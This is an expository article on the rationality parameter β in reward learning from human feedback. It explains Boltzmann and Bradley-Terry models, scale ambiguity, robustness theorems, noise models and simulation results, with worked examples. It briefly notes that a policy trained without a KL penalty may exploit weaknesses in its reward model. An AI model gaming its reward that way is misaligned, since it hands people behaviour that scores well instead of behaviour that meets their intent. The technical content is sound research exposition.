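# Assuming a known teacher noise level in reinforcement learning from human feedback

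## How reward learning models a teacher who makes mistakes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour. Developers use it when nobody can write down the objective exactly but people can recognise a good result, such as a helpful answer or a simulated robot's backflip. These people, the system's teachers, sometimes prefer the worse option, so the system needs an assumption about how often that happens and on which questions. The usual assumption is a formula with one free number, the rationality parameter β. A higher β describes a teacher who errs less often. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) observe that earlier work often left β out of the formula, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, or fixed it at a rule-of-thumb value.

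### From comparisons to a trained policy

With language models, developers start with a model already trained to imitate good human-written answers. They first collect comparisons, in which a teacher sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example from PRISM, a dataset of such judgments. The prompt asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The teacher preferred GPT-4's answer. Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and it can be quick. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the method up to deep neural networks. They showed contractors pairs of video clips one or two seconds long,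 and the average comparison took three to five seconds.

In the second step, developers fit a reward model, a function that scores every answer, to the comparisons. For language models, it is often another language model whose final layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. If the preferred answer has score r₊ and the rejected one r₋, the standard training loss is −ln σ(r₊ − r₋), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. Minimising it over the whole dataset makes the teachers' recorded choices as probable as possible under a particular theory of how teachers choose.

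The third step trains the language model itself by reinforcement learning, so that it produces answers with high scores. In the vocabulary of the field the model is now a policy, π, and its training maximises

expected score − λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the starting model, π_ref. The KL coefficient λ sets how strongly training penalizes this movement. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from π_ref and exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving. No teacher takes part in this step unless developers collect new comparisons, so developers have to build any assumption about teachers' mistakes into the second step.

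### The Boltzmann model

Let answers A and B have true rewards r_A and r_B, and call the difference r_A − r_B the reward gap, Δ. The Boltzmann model assumes that a teacher chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × reward). For two options this gives

P(A over B) = exp(βr_A) / (exp(βr_A) + exp(βr_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

At β = 0, the teacher picks between the two answers at random, regardless of the gap between them. As β goes to infinity, the probability that the teacher picks the better answer approaches certainty, even when the gap is small. For values in between, mistakes are common when the answers are close and become rare as the gap grows.

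The formula is simpler when written in log-odds. If a teacher chooses A with probability P, the log-odds of that choice are ln(P/(1 − P)), which is zero for an even chance and grows without limit as P approaches 1. Under the Boltzmann model the log-odds equal βΔ, so doubling either β or the gap Δ doubles them.

Suppose that three answers, A, B and C, have true rewards 2, 1 and 0. Three teachers with different values of β would then choose as follows:

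| β | A over B (gap of 1) | A over C (gap of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

B against C gives the same probabilities as A against B, since the gap is 1 in both cases. Several numbers occur twice in the table because the probability depends only on the product of β and the gap.

This formula can be derived in more than one way. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, class it as a random utility model, in which choices depend on hidden rewards plus noise. The teacher perceives each answer's reward with some random error and picks whichever looks higher. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the result is exactly the logistic formula. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, start instead from a teacher who settles for a reward that is,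 on average, within some margin of the best. Assuming as little as possible beyond that (formally, taking the distribution with maximum entropy) again gives the Boltzmann model, and a wider margin means a lower β. Both derivations rest on assumptions, so they make the model reasonable but don't show that people actually choose this way.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo studied the two-option formula in the 1920s. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, whose names it now bears, presented it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce based a model of choice among many options on the axiom that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on what else is on offer. The model entered AI through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. According to Ghosal and colleagues, early research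 in that field, around 2000, assumed that the person behaved optimally. Several groups then adopted the Boltzmann model, which allows for mistakes, for different reasons, and researchers later extended it from demonstrations to comparisons.

### Demonstrations and stop commands

Jeon and colleagues showed that the same formula can cover many other kinds of feedback. To apply it, one must specify the set of options the person was choosing from, which may be implicit, and a rule that translates each option into something with a reward, such as a path for a robot to follow.

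In a demonstration, the options are all the behaviours the person could have shown. The probability of each is exp(β × its reward), divided by the sum of that expression over all the options. If A, B and C were the only possible answers, a teacher with β = 1 would write A with probability 0.67, B with 0.24 and C with 0.09. The odds of A against B are the same 2.7 to 1 as in a direct comparison, as Luce's axiom requires.

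A person who stops a robot could also have left it alone, so Jeon and colleagues treat a stop command as a comparison between the path the robot was going to follow and one that is identical up to the stop, after which the robot stands still. The two-option formula applies, with Δ as the difference in reward between the two paths. Ghosal and colleagues instead treat the command as a choice among all the moments at which the person could have stopped the robot.

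Implicit options make this approach widely applicable but also risky. Jeon and colleagues warn that a designer who cannot observe the options may get them wrong and then infer the wrong reward. This problem mostly goes away when the teacher chooses between two answers on a screen, so β is the main thing left to assume.

### What mistakes reveal

Under the Boltzmann model, a teacher's mistakes do some harm but also provide information that a perfect teacher cannot.

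A teacher who never errs gives the same labels for any rewards that rank A above B and B above C, including 100, 1 and 0. The comparisons therefore show the order of the answers but not the distances between them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example in which this matters. An agent can take a safe action, worth 0, or a risky one that is equally likely to bring a loss of 10 or a win. An error-free teacher comparing the outcomes will prefer the win to the safe result, and the safe result to the loss, as long as the win is worth more than 0. But the risky action is better on average only if the win is worth more than 10, and no number of error-free comparisons between these outcomes can determine whether it is.

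Suppose the learner knows that a teacher has β = 1. Over 1,000 comparisons of each pair, the teacher chooses A over B about 731 times and A over C about 881 times. The log-odds are ln(731/269) ≈ 1 and ln(881/119) ≈ 2, which equal the two reward gaps because β = 1. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a teacher who occasionally mixes up alternatives of similar value. The learner can infer from the occasional choice of B that its reward is not far below A's.

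The best noise level for measuring a gap depends on the gap's size. By the usual large-sample formula, the variance of the estimated gap after n comparisons is about 1/(nβ²P(1 − P)). To measure the gap between A and B with a standard error of 0.1, a learner needs roughly 1,700 comparisons from a teacher with β = 0.5, 510 at β = 1 and 240 at β = 2. The number then rises to about 600 at β = 5 and 22,000 at β = 10, because the teacher makes so few mistakes that the learner has little to count. The learner needs the fewest comparisons near β = 2.4, where the teacher is wrong about 8% of the time.

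Besides measuring the gap, a learner must find out which answer is better, and a reliable teacher is preferable for that. Barnett and colleagues worked out the trade-off for a learner whose beliefs about the gap follow a bell curve. A teacher with a high β is more informative while those beliefs are broad or centred on zero, but one with a lower β is more informative once they are narrow and clearly to one side of zero. Like the calculations above, theirs assumes each teacher's β is known.

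### Three things that β is not

**The KL coefficient.** In papers on direct preference optimization (DPO), the letter β usually stands for what this text writes as λ. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed DPO as a way to train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy that solves the third step of RLHF exactly gives each answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/λ). Solving for the reward gives r(y) = λ ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt and so cancels from the gap. Putting this into the two-option formula yields

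P(A over B) = σ(λ ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − λ ln(π(B)/π_ref(B))).

The coefficient now sits inside the logistic function, where a teacher's rationality parameter would go, but it is still a training setting that the developer picks. The teacher's own β does not appear in the formula, so its value is implicitly 1. Halpern and colleagues instead write β for 1/λ. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) uses both quantities, with β for the DPO coefficient and ω for the teacher's noise level, the inverse of the rationality parameter.

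Language model software divides the model's raw scores for each possible next word by a sampling temperature before converting them into probabilities. A higher temperature gives more random text. The mathematics is the same as for a noisy teacher, and some authors borrow the word. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call β an inverse temperature. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives its simulated teachers a temperature T = 1/β. If such a teacher labels a pair correctly 90% of the time at T = 1, it does so only 75% of the time at T = 2, because the log-odds drop from 2.2 to 1.1. A developer can change a language model's sampling temperature but has to assume or estimate a human teacher's β, which is a property of that person's judgments.

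Im and Li formally define two kinds of label noise. In one, the chance of a wrong label depends on the reward gap, as in the Boltzmann model. In the other, each label flips with a fixed probability ε, whatever the gap. A flipping teacher with ε = 0.27 chooses A over B with probability 0.73, the same as a Boltzmann teacher with β = 1. Between A and C, the Boltzmann teacher chooses A with probability 0.88, while the flipping teacher stays at 0.73, so telling the two apart requires pairs with different gaps. The flipping teacher's mistakes also can't be used to measure the size of a reward gap, because the log-odds are the same for every pair.

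Researchers use both kinds. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, included one artificial teacher with β = 1 and no flips, and another whose only errors came from flipping 10% of its labels. The two learning algorithms they tested often did poorly with either teacher. Crowd-BT, a 2013 method for ranking from crowdsourced comparisons, adds a separate flip rate for each worker to the Bradley-Terry formula. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, instead give each worker a separate β, which they argue is more natural.

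Christiano and colleagues combined the two by assuming a 10% chance that the teacher answers at random, which caps the probability of a correct choice at 0.95. They did this because human raters keep making some errors even when the difference between two clips is extreme. Under the pure Boltzmann model with β = 1 and a gap of 10, the teacher errs only about once in 22,000 comparisons, so a single careless click on such a pair would count heavily against a correct reward model.

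Recent work on language model data tends to favor noise models in which the chance of error depends on the pair. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests its method with both kinds of noise and calls gap-dependent noise more realistic. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) likewise says that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. It estimates that 38.97% of the 321,600 comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of human judgments from Anthropic, are noisy, while Im and Li cite work that puts the share above 25%. Neither percentage identifies the kind of noise, because a constant flip rate could produce the same totals as gap-dependent errors. If every pair had the same gap, error rates of 39% and 25% would correspond to βΔ values of about 0.45 and 1.1.

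## Why the noise level is fixed in advance, and when that does no harm

The Boltzmann model leaves the value of β open, and developers usually fill it in before they have seen a single judgment.

### What developers assume

Christiano and colleagues applied the two-option formula to the total predicted reward of each video clip, without β. They also chose a 10% rate of random answers in advance, but this constant does not replace β. A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues used the same formula to train agents on nine video games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018).

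Ghosal and colleagues cite both papers as examples of leaving β out. Their examples of using a rule-of-thumb constant range from Ramachandran and Amir (2007) to Jeon and colleagues (2020). *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) treats the β of a person's demonstrations as a hyperparameter, a setting the developer picks, like a learning rate. The robot forms its first beliefs about the reward from demonstrations and refines them with comparisons, so the chosen β determines how much weight the demonstrations get relative to the later comparisons.

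Some recent robotics work replaces the single constant with a more detailed assumption. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), β is a list of numbers, one for each feature on which two paths may differ. A zero means the person ignored that feature. The robot sets the list before each question, based on which features it expects the person to attend to.

For language models, β is usually 1 because the standard loss leaves it out. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues write in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (2023) that almost all deployed systems assume all the feedback came from one teacher with a fixed noise level. They name three language model projects (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020; Bai and colleagues, 2022; Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) and note that annotators and researchers in such projects disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

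The practice continues in 2026. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses Christiano and colleagues' formula, again without β, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a fixed β as the standard approach before proposing to vary it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) includes a noise scale τ, the inverse of β, in its model of RLHF, but then sets it to 1 "for the rest of the paper for simplicity".

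### The scale ambiguity

The best justification for fixing the noise level in advance is mathematical. Under the Boltzmann model, the log-odds of a choice equal βΔ, where Δ is the reward gap between the options. Multiplying every true reward by a positive number c changes each gap to cΔ, and dividing β by c then leaves the log-odds unchanged, because (β/c) × cΔ = βΔ. A teacher with noise parameter β and rewards r therefore answers every question with the same probabilities as a teacher with β/c and rewards cr, so no number of comparisons could tell them apart.

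The assumed value β̂ selects one of these equivalent descriptions. With enough data, a reward model's predicted log-odds match the observed ones, so β̂ times the learned gap equals β times the true gap:

learned gap = (β/β̂) × Δ.

The answers A, B and C from before have true rewards 2, 1 and 0. A teacher with β = 1 picks A over B 73% of the time, which gives log-odds of 1. A system that assumes β̂ = 2 divides this by 2 and learns a gap of 0.5 between A and B, half the true one. It also halves the gap between A and C. The table shows what three systems would learn from this teacher. It puts C at 0 in each case, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves the gaps unchanged.

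| Assumed β̂ | Learned reward of A | B | C | Predicted A over B | Predicted A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

All three systems rank the answers correctly and make identical predictions, so they will be equally accurate on fresh comparisons. A good score on such a test is therefore no evidence that β̂ is right.

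A value of β therefore has meaning only relative to a unit of reward. Christiano and colleagues liken their learned rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. This corresponds to β = ln(10)/400, or about 0.006. The value is small because an Elo point is a small unit, so it doesn't show how erratic chess players are. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by measuring utility in multiples of a fixed number of tokens, the currency of the games it studies, so that its estimates of β have the same meaning in every game.

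Setting β to 1 instead defines the unit of reward by the teacher's noise. One unit is then the reward gap at which this teacher picks the better answer 73% of the time. Economists call the formula the binary logit model (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026), and they too normally fix its noise scale by convention. Dong and colleagues' simplification, setting τ to 1, is harmless for the same reason. Each annotator in their model has a separate utility function that can take any scale, so the simplification only changes the units of those utilities. Their results concern how well a single reward can reproduce the annotators' choice probabilities.

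### Convenience, missing records and later tuning

There are also practical reasons for fixing β, and they are weaker.

One reason to fix the noise level β in advance is that it makes fitting easier. With β fixed, learning a reward from comparisons is an ordinary classification problem. If the reward is also a weighted sum of known features, the loss is convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a false minimum. When the reward can take any scale, fitting β as well gains nothing, because rescaling the reward can offset any change in β and many pairs of the two fit equally well. If something else fixes the reward's scale, the data do contain information about β, but fitting both together is generally not a convex problem. Fixing β still makes fitting easier in that case, but this is no reason to think that 1 is the correct value. The benefit is smaller for large neural reward models, whose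 loss is already non-convex in the network's weights.

Another reason is that the data may not record enough to estimate β. Suppose a data set lists only a prompt, the answer a teacher chose and the answer the teacher rejected. Without the teachers' identities, nobody can fit a separate β for each of them, and if each question appears only once, nobody can count how often teachers agree on it. Even repeated questions would not be enough to recover β, because the disagreement rate depends on the product of β and the gap Δ. Two teachers with the same β who judge the same pair disagree with probability 2P(1 − P), where P is the chance that a given teacher picks the better answer. If every pair had the same gap and the teachers wanted the same things, the disagreement rates of 23% and 37% that Freedman and colleagues cite would imply a P of about 0.87 and 0.75, and so a βΔ of about 1.9 and 1.1.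 Missing records explain why a developer would use one β for everybody, but they don't explain why it is set to 1.

Developers may also expect later tuning to correct any error, and in some systems it does. Christiano and colleagues normalised the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation before training the policy on them. Ibarz and colleagues call the scale of their reward model "arbitrary". Because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the size of rewards, they rescaled the model's output every 100,000 steps to a standard deviation of 0.05, a value they found by experiment. This rescaling removes the effect of β̂ completely. It would turn all three sets of learned rewards in the table above into about 0.06 for A, 0 for B and −0.06 for C, so the policy would train on the same numbers in each case.

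This remedy has two limits. First, the developer needs some way to tell which scale works best. Ibarz and colleagues could check their agents against the game's own score, but a developer who uses human feedback because no such score exists has to collect more judgments to evaluate each setting. Second, rescaling multiplies all gaps between rewards by the same factor, so it can't correct their proportions. In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, agents trained on human feedback did clearly worse than those trained on simulated feedback. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this mainly to teachers who tried to steer the agent by favouring promising intermediate behaviour, which distorted the learned reward. They checked for such distortions by plotting learned reward against true reward. They counted any straight line as perfect alignment, whatever its slope, and a wrong β̂ on its own changes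 only the slope.

### Skalse and Abate's theorem

The table covers three answers to one prompt. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked more generally how far real behaviour can depart from the assumed model of the teacher before the learner draws false conclusions about the reward. They studied demonstrations in an environment with finitely many states and actions. The teacher's behaviour is a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the total future reward the teacher can expect after taking a and then acting optimally.

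Let f be the learner's model of the teacher, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and let g be the rule the teacher really follows. Given unlimited demonstrations, the learner sees the teacher's policy g(R*) exactly, where R* is the true reward, and settles on some reward R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if R_H is equivalent to R*, whatever R* is. To exclude degenerate cases, they also require that f and g differ, that f lead to an equivalent reward when it is correct, and that the teacher never produce a policy that is impossible under f.

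Whether R_H and R* count as equivalent depends on the purpose. The stricter of the two standards requires them to rank all policies in the same order, while the looser one requires only that they have the same optimal policies.

Under the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model is robust to misspecification if and only if the teacher's true behavior also follows a Boltzmann model, with a different β. The error in β can be any size, as long as both values are positive and finite. The true β can even depend on the reward function, as it would if a teacher took more care when the whole task mattered more, but it has to be the same in every state.

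The proof first establishes when two reward functions rank all policies alike. A policy's expected total reward is a sum over all states and actions of the reward for taking that action in that state times how often the policy does so, with later visits discounted. Because the sum is linear in the visit frequencies, two reward functions can rank all policies alike only if one total is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Skalse and Abate show that this happens exactly when the reward functions differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping, and S′-redistribution. Potential shaping adds reward when the agent enters a state and subtracts a corresponding amount when it leaves. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

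Neither of these changes affects a Boltzmann teacher, because each action keeps the same advantage over its alternatives. But scaling the reward by c multiplies every advantage by c, so the exponent changes from β to cβ times the original advantage. The resulting policy is the same as that of a teacher with the original reward and a rationality parameter of cβ.

A general lemma connects these facts: f is robust to g exactly when g is equivalent to changing the reward in some way that preserves the ranking and then applying f. If f is a Boltzmann model, every such g is a Boltzmann model with some other β, and every other β can be obtained by scaling the reward. A Boltzmann model is therefore robust to any error in β but to no other errors.

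The second half depends on the stricter standard. If only the optimal policies matter, the Boltzmann model is robust to any teacher who takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often. Such teachers can make many kinds of mistake that no value of β describes. But training rarely reaches an optimal policy, so a developer usually also needs the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly.

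β is an unusual parameter in this respect. Skalse and Abate also considered a learner who assumes the wrong discount rate, which sets how much less later rewards count, or who is wrong about how actions change the environment. Apart from trivial environments, none of the standard models is robust to either error, even by the looser standard. They found this surprising for the discount rate, because researchers typically choose it somewhat arbitrarily too.

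A model that assumes a perfectly optimal teacher (β̂ = ∞) has no tolerance. It uses only the set of actions the teacher takes and ignores how often the teacher takes each one. Suppose there is a single state and the only possible actions are A, B and C. The learner can then observe only seven things, one for each non-empty set of actions, but there are infinitely many ways to rank the policies that mix these actions. Even with a perfect teacher, who always picks A, the learner cannot find out whether B is better than C.

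By the looser standard, an optimal-teacher model can succeed when it is exactly right. If the teacher sometimes takes each optimal action and never takes any other, the learner observes exactly the set of optimal actions. But each possible set of observed actions then implies a different set of optimal actions, so any departure from the model leads the learner to the wrong set. For example, a Boltzmann teacher with β = 1 would choose A 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%. A learner who assumed that every observed action was optimal would conclude that all three are equally good, while a learner who assumed a Boltzmann teacher with β̂ = 2, or even β̂ = 20, would still rank them correctly.

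The theorem is about demonstrations, but its result that a wrong noise level can be harmless also applies to comparisons. The learned reward gaps are β/β̂ times the true ones, so the learned reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

### When fixing β is only a choice of units

Fixing β in advance does no harm when five conditions hold: the same β governs every judgment, the learned reward can take any scale, there is ample data, teachers make the kind of mistakes the model assumes, and the developer uses the reward only to rank policies. Fixing β then only sets the units of the reward, but if any condition fails, it becomes a claim about people that could be false.

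Assuming one β for all teachers can put policies in the wrong order when the teachers' noise levels differ. For example, answers A, B and C might have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If teachers with β = 1 compare A with B, and more careful teachers with β = 3 compare B with C, the log-odds of preferring the better answer are 1 and 3. A system that assumes β̂ = 1 for everyone then learns rewards of 4, 3 and 0. The three answers are still in the right order, but policies that mix them may not be. Giving A 60% of the time and C 40% is truly worth 1.2, more than the 1 for always giving B. Under the learned rewards, the mixture is worth 2.4 and B is worth 3. Changing the shared β̂ would rescale both learned values and leave B ahead.

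Fixing β in advance does no harm when the reward can take any scale, but the reward in *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cannot. The paper adapts a model to a user by learning how much weight the user gives to each of several known reward functions. The weights are positive and sum to 1, and the method normalises the differences between outputs so that the weighted gap never exceeds 1. With β fixed at 1, the log-odds could not exceed 1 either, so the model could not predict any choice with more than 73% confidence. It could not represent a user who picks the better output 90% of the time, since that takes log-odds of 2.2. The paper therefore keeps a temperature in the formula, which can be distinguished from the reward's scale because the weights must sum to 1.

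Many systems restrict the scale less visibly. Ibarz and colleagues, who had only a few thousand pairs of clips, penalised large outputs of the reward model to prevent overfitting. In the A/B/C example, a system with β̂ = 0.5 has to learn gaps four times as large as one with β̂ = 2 to make the same predictions. If the penalty grows with the square of the output, the first system's penalty is sixteen times as large, so training pulls its rewards together more strongly. Christiano and colleagues also penalised their reward models, but they adjusted the strength of the penalty to keep the loss on held-out data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss, which probably offsets part of the effect. The same issue arises for a Bayesian learner with prior beliefs about how large rewards are likely to be, because those beliefs also favour some scales over others.

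**Ample data.** Skalse and Abate's theorem and the formula for the learned gap both assume unlimited data. If the teacher with β = 1 compares A with B only five times, there is a 21% chance that they pick A every time. The observed log-odds are then infinite, and the larger the gap a reward model assigns, the better it fits. Only the penalty, the prior beliefs or the end of training stops the gap from growing, and under any of these a change in β̂ can do more than rescale the answer. With few judgments, a β̂ that is too high also makes the learner overconfident, as Ghosal and colleagues show.

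**The right form of noise.** Suppose that a teacher has β = 1 but answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. The teacher compares outcomes worth 10, 4 and 0, with equally many comparisons of each pair. The error rate is between 5% and 7% for every pair, because the gaps are so large that nearly all the mistakes come from random answers. A pure Boltzmann model with β̂ = 1 fitted to these choices learns rewards of about 4.45, 2.15 and 0, which moves the middle outcome from 40% to 48% of the way up the scale. A gamble with a 45% chance of the best outcome and a 55% chance of the worst is truly better than the middle outcome, at 4.5 against 4. The learned rewards rank it lower, at about 2.0 against 2.15, and no choice of β̂ would correct that ranking.

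People's behaviour never fits the assumed form exactly. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science, and they cite evidence that human data differ observably from data simulated with the standard models. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured how large the resulting errors can get. Their distance between two reward functions is zero whenever the two rank all policies alike, so a change of scale does not count as an error. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the learned reward. Their definition of robustness requires a guarantee for every reward function under consideration, so this is a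 worst-case result, and typical errors may be smaller.

Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use comparisons to learn what an expert believes, for instance about which settings of a learning algorithm will work well. They want the whole probability distribution, and they take the logarithm of its density as the reward. A wrong β̂ multiplies this logarithm by β/β̂, which raises the density to that power. If the expert's belief is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the system assumes β̂ = 2 when β = 1, it recovers one with a standard deviation of about 14. The most likely value is right, but the expert appears less certain than they are. Mikkola and colleagues state that exact recovery requires knowing both the form and the level of the noise, and they treat both as known.

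Ranking the options correctly is also not enough when a system has to weigh the learned reward against something measured in other units. In Freedman and colleagues' framework, a system can pay a teacher for another judgment before it acts. Suppose a judgment costs 0.7 and would lead the system to choose A instead of B, a true gain of 1. With β̂ = 2, the system estimates the gain as only 0.5, so it does not ask. The third step of RLHF makes a similar trade-off between the learned reward and a KL penalty, whose units do not change with β̂.

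## What a wrong noise level does to the learned reward

When something restricts the scale of the learned reward, rescaling can no longer cancel an error in β̂, so the error can change which reward the system learns. This is easiest to see with one teacher, a few judgments and candidate rewards of fixed size.

### One slip against four correct answers

Suppose a system must choose between two candidate rewards, the true one and a rival, after a teacher compares two answers to each of five questions. Under the true reward, the better answer leads by 3 on question Q and by 1 on each of the other four. The rival prefers the worse answer every time, by 0.2 on Q and by 0.5 on each of the others. The teacher mistakenly picks the worse answer on Q and picks the better one on the other four, so the true reward agrees with four of the teacher's choices and the rival with one.

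For each reward, the system adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the teacher's five choices. The reward with the higher total fits better. (The totals in the table are rounded separately.)

| Assumed β̂ | Reward | Slip on Q | Four correct answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | True | −1.70 | −1.90 | −3.60 |
| 0.5 | Rival | −0.64 | −3.30 | −3.95 |
| 2 | True | −6.00 | −0.51 | −6.51 |
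| 2 | Rival | −0.51 | −5.25 | −5.77 |

The answers are 1.4 times as probable under the true reward as under the rival when β̂ = 0.5, but 2.1 times as probable under the rival when β̂ = 2. The preference switches at a β̂ of about 1.26. Overestimating the teacher's reliability can therefore make one mistake outweigh four correct answers.

This happens because an answer that contradicts a reward can lower that reward's total much more than an answer that agrees with it. An answer that agrees lowers the total by at most ln 2, or 0.69, and by less as β̂ rises. An answer that contradicts a gap of size g lowers it by ln(1 + exp(β̂g)), which has no upper limit and is close to β̂g when β̂ is large. At a high β̂, the comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the sum of the contradicted gaps, which is 3 for the true reward and 4 × 0.5 = 2 for the rival. A teacher with β = 0.5 would slip on Q 18%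 of the time, but the chance is only about one in 400 under a model with β̂ = 2, so four mild mistakes seem a better explanation than one slip on Q.

The example depends on the fixed scale. If the system could also multiply each reward by any positive number, the true reward would have a higher total than the rival at every β̂. The best multiple of the true reward would always total −3.43, while every positive multiple of the rival would total less than −3.47, the total for a teacher who answers at random.

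One set of answers could be a fluke, so it helps to average over all 32 possible sets. Suppose the teacher has β = 1, the two rewards are equally likely at the start, and the system picks the reward that fits the answers better. The system makes the same decisions with β̂ = 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and is wrong 16% of the time. With β̂ = 2 or 4, it is wrong 20% of the time. For a more careful teacher with β = 2, low values of β̂ lead to more errors, but the error rates are small, at 5.0% with the correct β̂ and 6.4% with β̂ = 0.5.

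### Simulations with five pieces of feedback

Ghosal and colleagues studied the same situation in simulation. Their environment is a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, with a goal in the bottom-right corner that ends the episode. A reward function assigns a number to each colour, and the squares of the four numbers must sum to 1 (unit norm), which fixes the reward's scale. They covered the possible rewards with a grid of 1,000 points, which let them calculate the system's beliefs exactly.

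A simulated Boltzmann teacher with a chosen β then gave five pieces of feedback in response to randomly selected queries. Depending on the experiment, the feedback consisted of demonstrations, comparisons of two paths, or stop commands. The system updated the probability of each of the 1,000 rewards, averaged the rewards weighted by those probabilities, and planned the best behaviour for that average. Ghosal and colleagues compared three conditions: a default system with β̂ = 1, a fitted system that first estimated β from separate tasks with known rewards, and an oracle that knew the true β.

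They judged each system by its regret,

regret = 1 − (R_learned − R_random) / (R_true − R_random).

Here R_learned is the true reward the system earns, R_true is what it could have earned by planning with the true reward, and R_random is what random behaviour earns. A regret of 0 means the system lost nothing by having to learn the reward, and a regret of 1 means it did no better than random behaviour.

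When the teacher was very noisy, the default system had much higher regret than the fitted one, which came close to the oracle. The default system did about as well as the other two when the teacher was more reliable than β̂ = 1 implies. Ghosal and colleagues warn in their abstract that overestimating rationality can have "dire effects", and they advise developers who cannot estimate β accurately to err on the low side.

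However, this comparison confounds the direction of the error with how noisy the teacher is. Since the default was always 1, β̂ was too high only for noisy teachers and too low only for careful ones. Five answers from a careful teacher contain few mistakes, so a wrong β̂ can do less damage. Ghosal and colleagues also varied β̂ for the same teachers, who gave short-sighted demonstrations. Lowering the default from 1 to 0.5 brought its regret closer to that of the fitted system, and raising it to 5 made the regret worse. This supports the asymmetry more directly, although these teachers had a systematic bias as well as random noise.

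The results also depend on the measure. When Ghosal and colleagues compared the learned and true rewards by squared error, underestimating β did cause harm. The default system had a higher error than the other two, although its regret was about the same. Their explanation is that adding a constant to a reward can leave behaviour unchanged. This is doubtful in this grid because reaching the goal ends the episode, so adding a positive constant to the reward for every step could make it worthwhile to stay away from the goal.

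Shrinkage is a more likely cause. A low β̂ leaves the system's beliefs spread over many unit-norm rewards, and the average of unit vectors that point in different directions is shorter than any of them. An average with the right direction but half the right length has a squared error of 0.25 and zero regret. Underestimation is therefore more harmful when a developer needs the size of the reward as well as the behaviour it leads to.

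### Three propositions and their limits

Ghosal and colleagues offer three short propositions to explain the asymmetry. The effect they describe is real, but none of the propositions holds as generally as stated.

One claim is that if the teacher is optimal, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any β̂, meaning that no other reward makes the teacher's choices more probable. If this were right, a low β̂ would do little harm with a perfect teacher. The proof starts from the fact that the chosen option has the highest true reward of the available options. It then assumes that no other reward gives that option a higher value, which does not follow. It also drops the sum in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, although that sum depends on the reward.

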